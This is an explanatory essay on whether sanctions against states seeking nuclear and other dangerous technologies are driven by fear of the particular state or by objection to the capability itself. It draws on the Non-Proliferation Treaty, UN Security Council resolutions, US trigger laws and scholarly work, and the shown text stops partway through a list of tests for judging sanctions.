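# What drives sanctions against states that pursue dangerous technologies: the threat they pose or the capability itself

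## Sanctions, dangerous technologies and the two explanations

Sanctions are economic or political penalties that a state or an international body (the sender) imposes to change, limit or punish what another state (the target) does. Senders have used sanctions in response to wars, coups, terrorism and human rights abuses. For about half a century, they have also used them against states that try to build nuclear weapons or buy the equipment for them. Senders also impose sanctions over chemical and biological weapons programmes, and some governments now restrict trade in the chips that advanced AI runs on.

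States that pursue dangerous technologies do not all get the same treatment. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear-armed states and estimate that in January 2026 North Korea had around 60 warheads and Israel around 90. The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear programme, and on Iran, which is not among the nine and denies wanting a bomb. It has never imposed them on Israel, whose government neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. The Council called on Israel in *Resolution 487 (1981)* to put its nuclear facilities under international inspection, but no penalty followed.

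Both explanations fit the fact that Iran and North Korea were sanctioned over their nuclear programs and Israel was not. The states imposing sanctions may have feared Iran and North Korea but not Israel. Or they may object to any state acquiring nuclear weapons, and Israel may have escaped sanctions because it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iran and North Korea had joined, and because it has a close ally with a veto on the UN Security Council.

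### What counts as a sanction

Sanctions on states come in three main kinds, which differ in who decides and who has to obey.

- UN sanctions rest on Article 41 of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council order measures short of armed force. A United Nations explainer sets out the procedure: at least nine of the fifteen members must vote in favour, none of the five permanent members may veto, and the measures then bind every UN member state.
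- Unilateral sanctions are those a single state imposes under its own law. They often go further than the UN requires. Collins-Chase (2023), in *Sanctions Primer*, gives the example of Iraq, where the UN list had 77 people and entities on it and the American list had 207.
- Secondary sanctions fall on third parties that deal with the target. A foreign bank that handles prohibited North Korean business breaks no law of its own country, perhaps, but it risks losing access to the US financial system. The sender makes outsiders choose.

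Iran has faced all three. The US Congressional Research Service dates the first Iran-related secondary sanctions to a 1996 law aimed at foreign firms developing Iranian oil, ten years before the UN imposed its own sanctions. The UN measures were suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal. Western governments hold that they returned in 2025, while Russia and China hold that they have ended permanently. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend independent monitoring of the sanctions, although eleven Security Council members had voted for it, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. So although UN sanctions formally bind every state, in practice they probably have an effect only where governments accept that they are in force.

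Export controls, which are closely related to sanctions, bar goods or technology from going to certain places or users without a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026) lists them among the forms sanctions can take, though Collins-Chase notes that some analysts would leave them out. The two are worth separating when the question is about motive, because a sanction responds to something the target has done or is doing, while an export control restricts access to means and need not involve an accusation. A government can refuse to ship uranium-enrichment equipment to a whole class of countries without believing that any one of them wants a bomb.

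Military force should also be considered separately from sanctions, because it may follow a different logic. Bélanger (2018), in *The Reputation for Restraint*, argues that since the 1970s the United States has opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to friends and foes alike, but has reserved preventive attacks for adversaries. He finds only two such American attacks in peacetime up to that point, the 1998 bombing and 2003 invasion of Iraq. The American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 fit his pattern. If he is right, an analysis that combines military force and sanctions will overstate how much sanctions depend on enmity.

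### Capability without a weapon

Most of the equipment at issue is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Uranium enrichment is the standard example. Centrifuges raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and much the same machines can enrich uranium to a few per cent for power-station fuel or to around ninety per cent for a bomb.

A state that has mastered such technology may have what specialists call a latent capability, meaning it has the technical ability to build a weapon but has not built one. This makes the sender's problem much harder, because the sender can detect an enrichment plant but not the intention behind it, which can change with a new government.

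The main international rules are in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet that definition. They may keep their weapons for now, but they promise not to pass them on, not to help other states make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nuclear material has not moved from peaceful uses into weapons. Under a standard agreement, inspectors verify what the state has declared. The weakness of this approach became clear when undeclared nuclear work was discovered in Iraq around the 1990–91 Gulf War. From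 1997 the agency therefore encouraged members to sign an Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare nuclear facilities that hold no nuclear material and lets inspectors take environmental samples more widely to look for traces at undeclared sites. The treaty allows eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but many states have been slow to do so. *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* (Kaplow, 2015) puts the average delay at nearly ten years. A member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

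The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid latent capability. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" of all members to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so a member can build up much of what a bomb would require while under inspection. Article III bars members from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state, friendly or hostile, unless safeguards apply to the material.

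### Two explanations

According to the threat explanation, senders impose sanctions because they fear what a particular state would do with the capability. The same centrifuge hall is therefore alarming in one country and tolerable in another. This distinction is reasonable because an ally's bomb adds little to the danger a sender faces, while an enemy's bomb could kill millions of the sender's citizens or give the enemy cover to attack its neighbours with conventional forces.

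The political scientist Matthew Kroenig distinguishes two versions of the idea. In one, states oppose the bomb in the hands of enemies and worry less about friends. In the other, a power that can invade or coerce a country objects to that country getting nuclear weapons because it would lose the freedom to do so, whether or not the two are on bad terms. Kroenig tested both against the policies of the great powers from 1945 to 2000 and found some support for each, but considerably more for the version about military freedom. A superpower that can send forces almost anywhere therefore has a selfish reason to oppose nearly every new nuclear state, including friends, and to outsiders its conduct would look a lot like a principled objection to the spread of the bomb.

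Kaplow suggests that a sender judges another state's intentions by its record of joining agreements. Several treaties of increasing strictness distinguish states more finely than one treaty can, because half-hearted states join only the less strict ones. Safeguards alone come in seven combinations, from no agreement at all to a full agreement with the Additional Protocol. A state that has joined the demanding agreements looks less likely to use a bomb to overturn the existing order, and Kaplow finds that such states are less likely to face sanctions if they do pursue one. He adds that senders may also be lenient for a reason unrelated to fear, because they expect a state with a good record to give way to diplomacy and so see sanctions as unnecessary.

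According to the proliferation explanation, senders impose sanctions because a state is pursuing a capability whose spread they think is dangerous whoever holds it. The United States has at times acted as if it believed this. Bell (2023) describes how it used alliances, arms transfers and economic sanctions to keep both adversaries and allies from getting nuclear weapons. In a review roundtable (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019), Andrew Coe reports from his work with Jane Vaynman that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed proliferation to every state, including some it only suspected of being interested. But senders may think a capability's spread is dangerous for at least three different reasons.

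One explanation for denying the bomb even to allies is that other states will follow. Nicholas Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) calls this the nuclear domino effect, meaning that one state's acquisition makes others more likely to acquire the bomb too. Miller argues that American officials were willing to consider letting some allies have the bomb until the Chinese test in 1964 and the Indian test in 1974 strengthened their expectation of this effect. If the effect is large, exceptions for friends lead to uncontrolled spread. In a roundtable on the book, Coe argues that it cannot be very large, because the United States managed to stop most other states even after several had succeeded. He thinks the more important reason was how the Soviet Union would respond. If the United States let its friends have the bomb, the Soviet Union would do the same for its own friends, and both would end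 up worse off than under a rule for everyone.

Coe's doubt about the size of the effect may not matter much for motive, since officials act on what they expect. Jayita Sarkar raises a more troubling point in the same roundtable. She points out that the Chinese and Indian tests set off acute fears in Washington that other states would follow, while the British and French tests and Israel's capability never did. If officials expected copying mainly after tests by states outside their own circle, then their worry about copying was partly a judgement about particular states.

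States may also want to protect the rules, because if one state breaks its commitments and nothing happens, the commitments of all the others are worth less. Kaplow says states press violators partly to protect the institution's reputation against future cheats. The argument came up again in September 2026, when the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council after inspectors could not get into certain nuclear sites. The American ambassador, speaking also for Britain, France and Germany, called the resolution necessary to "send the message that safeguards obligations are not optional", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador replied that American and Israeli strikes had made safe access impossible. Russia and China, which voted against, joined Iran in a statement warning that the decision risked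 politicising a technical matter. Their suspicion is hard to dismiss on the basis of the American statement alone, because a government that simply feared Iran would also have good reason to talk about rules.

Another worry is that the holder will lose control. Even if the government is not hostile, thieves may take material, an insider may sell designs, a weapon may go off by accident, or a pathogen may leak from a laboratory. Kristensen and Korda describe one way that even cautious governments could stumble into nuclear war. Several states field missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and a country under attack cannot tell which kind is coming. India's test in 1974 also showed officials in Washington how exports for peaceful purposes could feed a weapons programme. Of the three worries, this one seems to depend least on who the holder is, but the holder still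 matters. Kaplow suggests that senders expect states with a strong treaty record to be less likely to pass sensitive technology to others, and presumably they also trust some governments more than others to keep dangerous materials secure.

A state that imposes sanctions can have more than one motive. The Congressional Research Service lists both upholding international norms and keeping adversaries from certain military capabilities among the aims of American sanctions. Coe observes that several motives were usually present at once in the cases Miller studied. The useful question is which motive determines whether a state is sanctioned.

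### What hangs on the answer

Suppose a government plans to develop a technology that worries its neighbours, and wants to avoid sanctions. If threat drives sanctions, the government can avert them by reassuring other states. It can settle disputes, stay close to the states likely to impose sanctions, join the stricter agreements and make its intentions clear, and it might even keep the technology. If the capability itself drives sanctions, the government can improve its chances only by limiting what it builds and letting others inspect its work to check those limits.

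The two courses overlap in practice, because accepting inspectors is also a way of showing good faith. They differ in what a sender has to offer in return. Defense Priorities cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that the threat "One more step and I'll shoot" deters only if the other side also believes "And if you stop I won't." A sender that objects to a capability can make that second promise credibly, because it has no remaining objection once the capability is gone, but one that fears the government behind the capability may keep finding reasons for pressure.

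CNAS (2019), a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has badly undermined its own assurances in this way through three decades of dealings with Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya. It quotes Richard Nephew, a former sanctions official, who warns that targets lose the incentive to change once they conclude that almost nothing they do will satisfy the senders. Iran may have reasoned this way in September 2026, when President Masoud Pezeshkian said his country was willing to submit to verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

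## Working out what each explanation predicts

Since a sender usually has several motives at once, it helps to weigh them against each other in a simple decision rule. The rule is only an illustration with invented numbers, and probably no government has ever done the sum. Suppose a sender imposes sanctions when

r × (t × H + E) > C

where

- r is how far sanctions would cut the target's chance of getting the capability (0.2 means by 20 percentage points)
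- t is the chance that the target would use the capability against the sender
- H is the harm that such use would do
- E is the harm the sender expects from the spread of the capability whoever owns it, for example through accidents, theft or other states following
- C is what the sanctions would cost the sender.

The product t × H belongs to the threat explanation, because it depends on who the target is. E belongs to the proliferation explanation. Setting r at 0.2, H at 1000 and C at 15 gives these scores:

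| Target | t × H | Score if E = 20 | Score if E = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally (t = 0.01) | 10 | 6: no sanctions | 18: sanctions |
| Rival (t = 0.1) | 100 | 24: sanctions | 36: sanctions |

When E is 20, the sender sanctions the rival but not the ally, and the two differ only in how much the sender fears them. When E is 80, it sanctions both. Once E passes 75, the sender would sanction even a state it trusted completely, because 0.2 × 75 equals the cost of 15.

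Both explanations predict sanctions against a rival that pursues a dangerous technology. The best-known cases, in which hostile states build weapons and others punish them for it, are therefore almost no help in telling the explanations apart.

Real senders may not weigh things this neatly. In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) tested predictions from a standard bargaining model on threats and sanctions from 1945 to 2005. They found little sign that senders and targets responded to each other's costs and stakes as the model predicted. One reason they suggest is that governments do not control sanctions directly. A government passes a law, and firms obey it, evade it or find new customers, so the real cost may be a short period of adjustment instead of a steady loss. If so, a sender would have trouble estimating r or C in advance.

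### How much a friend's weapon matters

The size of E is disputed in Washington now that several American allies are debating whether to build nuclear weapons. Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, argues that E is large. He writes that if a nuclear-armed Japan fought China over disputed territory, it would still expect American help. China would also expect the United States to help Japan, and would plan strikes on American forces in the region. Allies close to an enemy would have very little time to decide whether to fire, and might give commanders advance authority to launch, which would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. These risks exist even if the ally never turns on the United States. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) also call the case for letting selected allies go nuclear "extremely weak".

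Not everyone agrees. *Friendly Proliferation*, a 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, drew on interviews with 42 experts at American think tanks and universities. Half of them opposed allies acquiring nuclear weapons. Nuclear specialists were the most strongly opposed, citing the risks of accidents, miscalculation and the collapse of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Experts on particular regions and on grand strategy were more open to it, partly because they thought allied weapons might help deter China. In the rule's terms, some of them seem to think that E is small for an ally, or even negative.

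E also differs from one sender to another. Kroenig (2009), in *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism*, adds that the spread of nuclear weapons is less threatening, and can be an advantage, for states that cannot send forces against the new nuclear state. The loss of military freedom that worries stronger powers is hard to classify. It resembles E because it does not depend on anyone firing the weapon or on the target being hostile, but it has little to do with the technology being dangerous in itself.

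E also varies by target. At least five of the experts whom CSIS interviewed said that the Trump administration was keeping strict limits on Taiwan, Ukraine and the Baltic states while relaxing them for partners it considered less risky. The fear was that any step towards a weapon in those exposed places could cause rapid escalation. Taiwan is hardly an enemy of the United States, so fear of what it would do to Americans cannot explain the strict limits. A sender can object to the capability itself and still treat states differently, because the same capability is more dangerous in some places than in others.

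Friendship may not last, either. Dalton points out that Washington overlooked Pakistan's nuclear work in the 1980s to get its help against the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, and that Pakistan's programme later supplied technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya. A weapon may stay in place for decades, so the sender should consider the average value of t over that time. If the ally has an even chance of becoming a rival, the average of its present and possible future values of t is 0.055, which raises its score with E at 20 from 6 to exactly 15. If rivalry is any more likely than that, the sender should sanction the ally now. A sender that makes no exceptions for friends could therefore be acting entirely out of fear of what each of them might become, although outsiders would take its policy for a principled stand against proliferation.

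### The cost of punishing a friend

C is the main reason an observer might misread the sender's motive. If E stays at 80 but sanctioning the ally costs the sender 25 instead of 15, the sender spares the ally, which still scores 18. It sanctions the rival, which scores 36 and costs 15 to sanction. An observer might conclude from this pattern that threat was the motive, even though E makes up 80 of the 90 points of harm that the sender expects from the ally's programme. Leniency to friends therefore does not prove that threat is the motive.

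C is probably higher for allies, because sanctions on an ally can disrupt trade, arms sales and joint defence, and may drive it away altogether. Highsmith (2023), a State Department lawyer for thirty years, expects in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* that a president might decide that security interests outweighed proliferation concerns and look for ways to give an ally relief. This was probably the usual calculation during the Cold War. The political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro studied American pressure on Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan over their nuclear programmes. According to the Wilson Center's page on his *Defending Frenemies*, he concluded that the ultimate goal of every administration from Kennedy to the elder Bush was to contain Soviet influence.

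Enmity can also make sanctions attractive, whether the dispute is over grain, human rights or centrifuges. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, assumes that a concession today affects later disputes, because one side comes out stronger or with a better reputation for toughness. A sender that expects many more disputes with a target will therefore accept sanctions that hurt it nearly as much as they hurt the target. It expects few disputes with an ally, so it threatens sanctions only if they would hurt the ally much more than they hurt itself. Morgan and Kobayashi find that, across all kinds of dispute, states were more likely to threaten sanctions against states with different alliances and states they were already in a military confrontation with. So one should check whether a sender treats a rival just as harshly in other disputes before taking its harsh response to the rival's nuclear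 programme as a sign that it feared the rival having a bomb.

The value of r may push the prediction the other way. Drezner expects allies to concede more than adversaries do, because they worry less about looking weak in the next quarrel. Dependent allies may give way before any sanctions begin, a selection effect that Nicholas Miller described in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). If r for the ally were 0.5, its score with E at 80 would be 45, above even the higher cost of 25. Dalton thinks this leverage has shrunk, though, because allies that already expect the United States to abandon them have less to fear from a threat that it will.

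One way to avoid the trap is to look at what the sender does when acting would do it little harm. Suppose that refusing the ally one type of nuclear export would harm the sender by only 5 and cut the ally's chance of success by 0.1. If E is 80, the ally scores 9, which is more than 5, so the sender refuses the export. If E is 20, the ally scores 3 and the sender does not. A government that objects to the capability but would lose too much by imposing full sanctions on an ally should still use private threats, delays and export refusals. If it does none of these things even when they would do it almost no harm, the threat explanation looks much better.

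### Predictions to check against the cases

The explanations differ in more than their treatment of allies. The table gives each in its pure form, with costs equal across targets.

| What to look at | If threat drives sanctions | If the capability drives sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Allies that pursue the capability | The sender leaves them alone or objects mildly | The sender sanctions them as it would anyone else |
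| Rivals that do not pursue it | The sender stays suspicious, blocks technology early and acts on thin evidence | The sender imposes no sanctions connected with the technology |
| Timing of sanctions | They follow a revolution, a war or a new hostile government, even if the programme has not moved | They follow steps in the programme, such as a new enrichment plant or a test |
| Who joins | States that the target could harm, while its friends stay out | A broad group that includes some of the target's friends |
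| Terms for lifting | A change in the target's wider conduct or its government | Verified limits on the capability, whoever governs |
| Effect of a treaty breach | It matters as evidence of intent, and a trusted state gets the benefit of the doubt | It counts against any state, but a state that never joined is not exempt |

The first two rows are the most useful because they separate hostility from capability. Timing is the next most useful, but a sender can also change its mind about the technology. According to a 2025 essay in the online journal War on the Rocks, the United States did not understand until the early 1960s, after France had sought its own bomb, why nuclear weapons held by friendly states would harm American interests. Such a change should lead the sender to treat many states more harshly at about the same time, with no new quarrel to explain it.

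A narrow coalition is weaker evidence for the threat explanation than it looks, because the United States could object to the capability in anyone's hands while other governments are indifferent to it. Kroenig argues that governments far from a new nuclear state hold back because they understand that the spread of the bomb constrains the United States and that they may gain from this.

The terms for lifting sanctions need similar care, and should be judged by what the sender believed at the time. CNAS notes that harsh sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after it had dismantled its weapons programmes following the 1991 Gulf War. Many officials wrongly believed the programmes were still active, so even a sender that cared only about the capability would have kept the sanctions. Their continuation therefore doesn't show that the sender objected to the government rather than the weapons.

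Scholars disagree about how breaking a treaty should affect sanctions. Kaplow explains that legal scholars tend to think joining a treaty and then breaking it is worse than doing the same thing without having joined, because only the member has broken the law. His own finding that a good treaty record makes sanctions less likely suggests the opposite. Both effects could apply to the same state, and his statistical results give some support to each.

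Comparing members with non-members also helps separate two ideas within the proliferation explanation. A sender that mainly wants to protect the rules has less reason to punish a state that never accepted them, while one that thinks the technology is dangerous should object to an enrichment plant in any state, member or not.

### Where the comparison goes wrong

Even with good cases, pursuing a weapon changes how others see a state. The rule treats t and the capability separately, but a sender that discovers a hidden enrichment plant will probably raise its estimate of t. A neutral state with t at 0.03 and E at 20 scores 10, and the sender does not sanction it. If the discovery persuades the sender that t is 0.1, the score rises to 24 and sanctions follow. The sanctions come after a step in the programme, as the proliferation explanation predicts, but fear accounts for the whole change. Kaplow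 makes a related point when he calls a treaty violation a strong signal of a state's intentions. Comparing secret programmes with openly declared ones may help separate the two explanations, because an inspected plant adds to a state's capability without the same suggestion of bad faith.

Foreign governments may also have missed some of the weapons programmes that historians now know about, and they could not have punished a programme they had not found. Kaplow argues that this would distort his results only if treaty membership affected how well states hid their work. He found the same pattern when he kept only programmes that had run for at least one, two or five years. Missed programmes are probably a bigger problem for a comparison of friends with rivals, since governments tend to spy harder on their rivals.

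Sometimes the sender knows about a programme and keeps quiet. Kaplow's check on a programme's age does not account for this, because one government can know an old programme well without it being officially acknowledged. Bell lists deals in which the United States kept the arsenals of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan opaque. Such silence may be a favour to a friendly state. It may also protect the rules, because announcing a violation that nobody can reverse might encourage other states to do the same.

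A single package of sanctions often serves several purposes. The sanctions on Iraq began in August 1990 as a response to its invasion of Kuwait. In April 1991 the Security Council extended them until Iraq revealed its weapons programmes, recognised the border with Kuwait and paid reparations. Drezner adds that the senders also wanted Saddam Hussein removed, though they did not state this demand. Labelling the whole case "weapons" or "aggression" therefore determines whether the sanctions seem to have lasted because of the capability or the threat. A better approach is to examine each demand separately and ask which restrictions the sender would lift if Iraq met it.

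Finally, officials give reasons that will persuade their audience. At the Security Council, a sender has to win over other governments, so a broken treaty is a more useful argument than its own fear of the target. A different argument may work at home. Thirteen of the experts in the CSIS study thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty would survive only if Washington defended it as a tool that directly serves American interests. Leaders may also impose sanctions mainly because voters want them to "do something", an explanation that Drezner found throughout earlier research. Public statements are therefore poor evidence of motive when they suit the audience. Private records are better evidence, as are cases in which a government gave up something valuable for the reason it stated.

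## Reading the legal grounds for sanctions

Laws and resolutions are also public statements, but they deserve close reading because governments negotiate the wording and it has consequences. The text usually establishes what the target did wrong, what it loses and what it must do before the sanctions end.

### Article 39 and the veto

Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council imposes sanctions in two steps. It first decides under Article 39 whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". If there is, it can order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade wholly or in part, closing transport and communication links, and breaking off diplomatic relations. Article 42 lets the Council use force if it considers these measures inadequate.

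The United Nations Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and Article 39 does not require a breach of law. The Security Council can therefore sanction a state that has kept every treaty it signed. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but that bar does not apply to enforcement under Chapter VII, which contains Articles 39 to 42, so a state cannot escape sanctions by arguing that its laboratories are a domestic matter.

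The Security Council has used the legal phrase "threat to the peace" to describe both particular governments that frighten others and the spread of a technology. The phrase is therefore broader than the threat explanation, though the two are easy to confuse.

A finding also requires that none of the five permanent members veto it. Since any one of them can block a finding against a friendly state, the lack of a finding is poor evidence that nobody sees a danger. In a debate on Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests, Egypt proposed that the veto should not apply when the Council helps a state under nuclear threat (United Nations, 1998), but the permanent members have kept their veto.

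### How proliferation became a threat to the peace

The UN Security Council first met at the level of heads of state and government on 31 January 1992. In the statement that followed, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), members declared that the spread of any weapon of mass destruction "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". That passage does not mention any particular country. Members also committed to preventing the spread of technology for researching or producing such weapons.

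Their promise to act on nuclear proliferation was narrower. Members said they would take "appropriate measures" over any violations that the IAEA reported to them, and a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty has far fewer obligations to violate. John Major, the British prime minister who chaired the meeting, said the statement had a "hard cutting edge" for use against those who breach their obligations. India, whose prime minister spoke that day, had not joined the treaty and tested nuclear weapons six years later.

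The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds states, unlike a statement by the Council's president. The resolution repeated that proliferation is a threat to peace, invoked Chapter VII of the UN Charter and gave every state three duties. States must not help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass laws forbidding such actors to make, hold or use these weapons. They must also guard sensitive materials and control their export, whether the buyer is a government or a private firm.

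Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, count this as only the second time since 1945 that the Council had used Chapter VII to make general rules rather than to deal with a particular situation. The first was its response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pakistan feared that the new resolution would open the way to sanctions or force against states that did not comply. Britain answered that the resolution did not authorise enforcement, and that any enforcement would need a new Council decision.

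Resolution 1540 is probably the closest the Council has come to adopting the proliferation explanation as law, because it applies to every state and names no enemy. But if Britain's answer is right, the resolution cannot bring sanctions on anyone by itself. The Council still has to choose a target, and its members may choose out of fear or friendship. The resolution is also less impartial than its opening words suggest. Its outright ban covers only non-state actors, and the Council added that nothing in it alters rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the five permanent members keep their arsenals. Those five also debated a draft for months before the ten elected members saw it, according to *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

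### Five resolutions compared

The Council's grounds for acting against particular states have varied a good deal.

| Target and resolution | What the Council objected to | Measures | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 418 (1977) | Conduct, with nuclear capability as an added worry | Arms embargo and a ban on nuclear weapons cooperation | None stated |
| Iraq, 687 (1991) | Conduct, capability and treaty breach | Continued trade embargo with exemptions, and an arms ban | Partly disarmament, partly wider conduct |
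| India and Pakistan, 1172 (1998) | Capability, shown by nuclear tests | None | Not needed |
| North Korea, 1718 (2006) | Capability, shown by a claimed test, and defiance of earlier demands | Bans on arms, nuclear technology and luxury goods, asset freezes, travel ban | Full compliance and a return to talks |
| Iran, 1737 (2006) | Enrichment and unmet demands from the IAEA and the Council | Bans on nuclear and missile goods, asset freezes | Verified suspension of enrichment, then full compliance |

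South Africa's case fits the threat explanation best. In Resolution 418, the UN Security Council (1977) condemned the government's repression of its black population and its attacks on neighbouring states, and expressed grave concern that South Africa was close to being able to produce nuclear weapons. The Council then found that South Africa's acquisition of arms was a threat to peace, "having regard to the policies and acts of the South African Government". Almost every state buys arms, so the objection was to this particular buyer. South Africa had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Council did not accuse it of breaking a nuclear treaty.

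The UN Security Council gave many more grounds against Iraq in *Resolution 687* (1991). It cited Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, its earlier use of chemical weapons, its missile attacks, and reports that it had sought nuclear materials in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council also mentioned the danger that all weapons of mass destruction pose in the Middle East, and described Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a region free of them. Twelve members voted for the resolution, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained.

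The terms for lifting the Iraqi sanctions reveal more about what drove them than the list of grievances does. The ban on buying Iraqi goods was to end once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for the invasion and agreed that Iraq had carried out the weapons provisions. Those conditions were mostly about capability. The Council would review the ban on selling goods to Iraq every sixty days and consider the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", a phrase that could cover almost anything. The same resolution therefore contained both explanations, with capability applying mainly to Iraq's exports and threat to its imports.

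India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In Resolution 1172, the Council unanimously condemned the tests, told both countries to stop their weapons programmes and encouraged other states to withhold equipment that might help. It repeated the 1992 declaration about proliferation but did not invoke Chapter VII. It described the tests as a serious threat to "global efforts towards nuclear non-proliferation and disarmament", which is weaker than finding a threat to the peace. The tests did not break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because neither country had joined it. Russia's representative, Sergey Lavrov, said that the economic sanctions some countries had already imposed were unjustified, and pointed out that the resolution contained none. His position suggests that Russia would have blocked any attempt to add them.

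North Korea received much harsher treatment eight years later. The Council imposed sanctions unanimously, five days after North Korea announced a nuclear test (United Nations, 2006). North Korea had demonstrated a capability, as India and Pakistan had, but unlike them it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then announced that it was leaving. It had also ignored a resolution on its missile launches in July and a warning from the Council three days before the test. It is therefore hard to attribute the contrast with 1998 to hostility alone.

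Iran's case shows how the UN Security Council can turn a lawful activity into an offence. Iran had not tested a nuclear device, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment. The IAEA's board had asked Iran to suspend enrichment to build confidence, and in July 2006 the Council made that suspension mandatory under Article 40, which covers provisional measures. Iran refused, and in December the Council imposed sanctions under Article 41. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) reproduces the Council's reasons, which include "proliferation risks", unanswered questions about possible military work, and Iran's failure to obey the earlier resolution. The Council recalled its responsibility for peace and security, but it did not expressly declare Iran's programme a threat to the peace.

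Iran's representative called the suspension an "unlawful demand" and said his country had already observed a suspension for two years. The case against Iran rested largely on what inspectors could not rule out. This is consistent with an objection to the capability itself, since an enrichment plant is dangerous whatever its owner intends. But distrust of Iran could also explain why the Council asked it to stop an activity the Council tolerated in other states.

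### American trigger laws

The Security Council decides each case by a vote. The US Congress has tried to limit presidents' discretion by writing trigger laws, which require sanctions once a defined act occurs. Four cover nuclear weapons. Two concern equipment for making bomb material, either by enriching uranium or by reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

| Law | What sets it off | What it cuts | Escape |
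|---|---|---|---|
| Symington Amendment, 1976 | Supplying or receiving enrichment equipment without full international safeguards | Economic and military aid | The president certifies that the cut would seriously harm vital US interests and that he has reliable assurances against a bomb |
| Glenn Amendment, 1977 | Supplying or receiving reprocessing equipment, or a nuclear test by a state that is not one of the five | Economic and military aid, and after a test also arms sales, credits and some exports | For transfers, a presidential waiver. For tests, by 1998 only a short delay, until Congress allowed waivers for India and Pakistan |
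| Pressler Amendment, 1985 | No yearly certificate from the president that Pakistan has no nuclear device and that aid will reduce the risk of its getting one | Aid and military sales to Pakistan | No waiver in the original law |
| Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act, 1994 | A person or firm knowingly helps a bomb programme through exports | US government purchases from that person or firm | The president may waive the ban after a year to protect vital US interests |

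The 1994 Act also repealed the original Symington and Glenn sections and, according to notes in the U.S. Code, enacted new versions in another part of the statute book. It added restrictions on bank loans and other finance to the penalties for a nuclear test. The U.S. Code (1995) places the ban on government purchases in the same package, so that the law could reach suppliers as well as the state building a bomb.

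Aid cut-offs mostly affect friendly states. Rennack (2007), in *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions*, explains that the earlier laws required cuts in foreign aid, and that Congress set explicit guidelines for trade sanctions only in 1990. A later edition from the Congressional Research Service names Iran, North Korea and Syria as governments under strong American proliferation sanctions. A law that only stopped aid would hardly have affected them. With the Symington and Glenn amendments, Congress was therefore threatening states that the United States was helping, which is difficult to explain by fear of enemies. Some members may have had one recipient in mind, though, and the Pressler Amendment names Pakistan.

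Waivers let the president consider the other motive. Except in the Pressler Amendment, the trigger depends only on what a state does, whichever state it is. The president then decides whether the penalty is worth imposing, and can take an alliance, a war or a military base into account. In the decision rule, Congress treats E as large for every state, but the president can waive sanctions because C is high or t is low. Presidents used this discretion for Pakistan, and the U.S. Code also records waivers for India and Pakistan in October 1999 and for India alone in March 2000.

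A waiver can be consistent with the purpose of the rule. *42 USC 2158*, a U.S. law on nuclear exports, lets the president continue exports if stopping them would be "seriously prejudicial to the achievement of United States non-proliferation objectives". The president might reasonably think that a country dependent on American fuel is easier to restrain than one that has been cut off. The clause also allows a waiver if stopping exports would "otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security". Either reason is enough, so a waiver alone does not show which one persuaded the president. The law also makes an exception for reprocessing transfers under international agreements that the United States supports, so some political judgement already goes into deciding which acts trigger a cutoff.

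The Pressler Amendment handles the same tension differently. To avoid sanctions, the president must certify that Pakistan has no bomb, whereas a waiver lets the president admit that a state has crossed the legal threshold and excuse it anyway. The certification requirement makes an exception harder to justify once the evidence of a bomb is strong, but it also gives the president a reason not to examine that evidence too closely.

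### Judging whether sanctions are justified

Why a sender imposed sanctions and whether it was right to do so are separate questions. A frightened government may have good grounds for fear, and a government devoted to non-proliferation may impose sanctions that are cruel or pointless. The Council's debates suggest six tests, and the first five are these:

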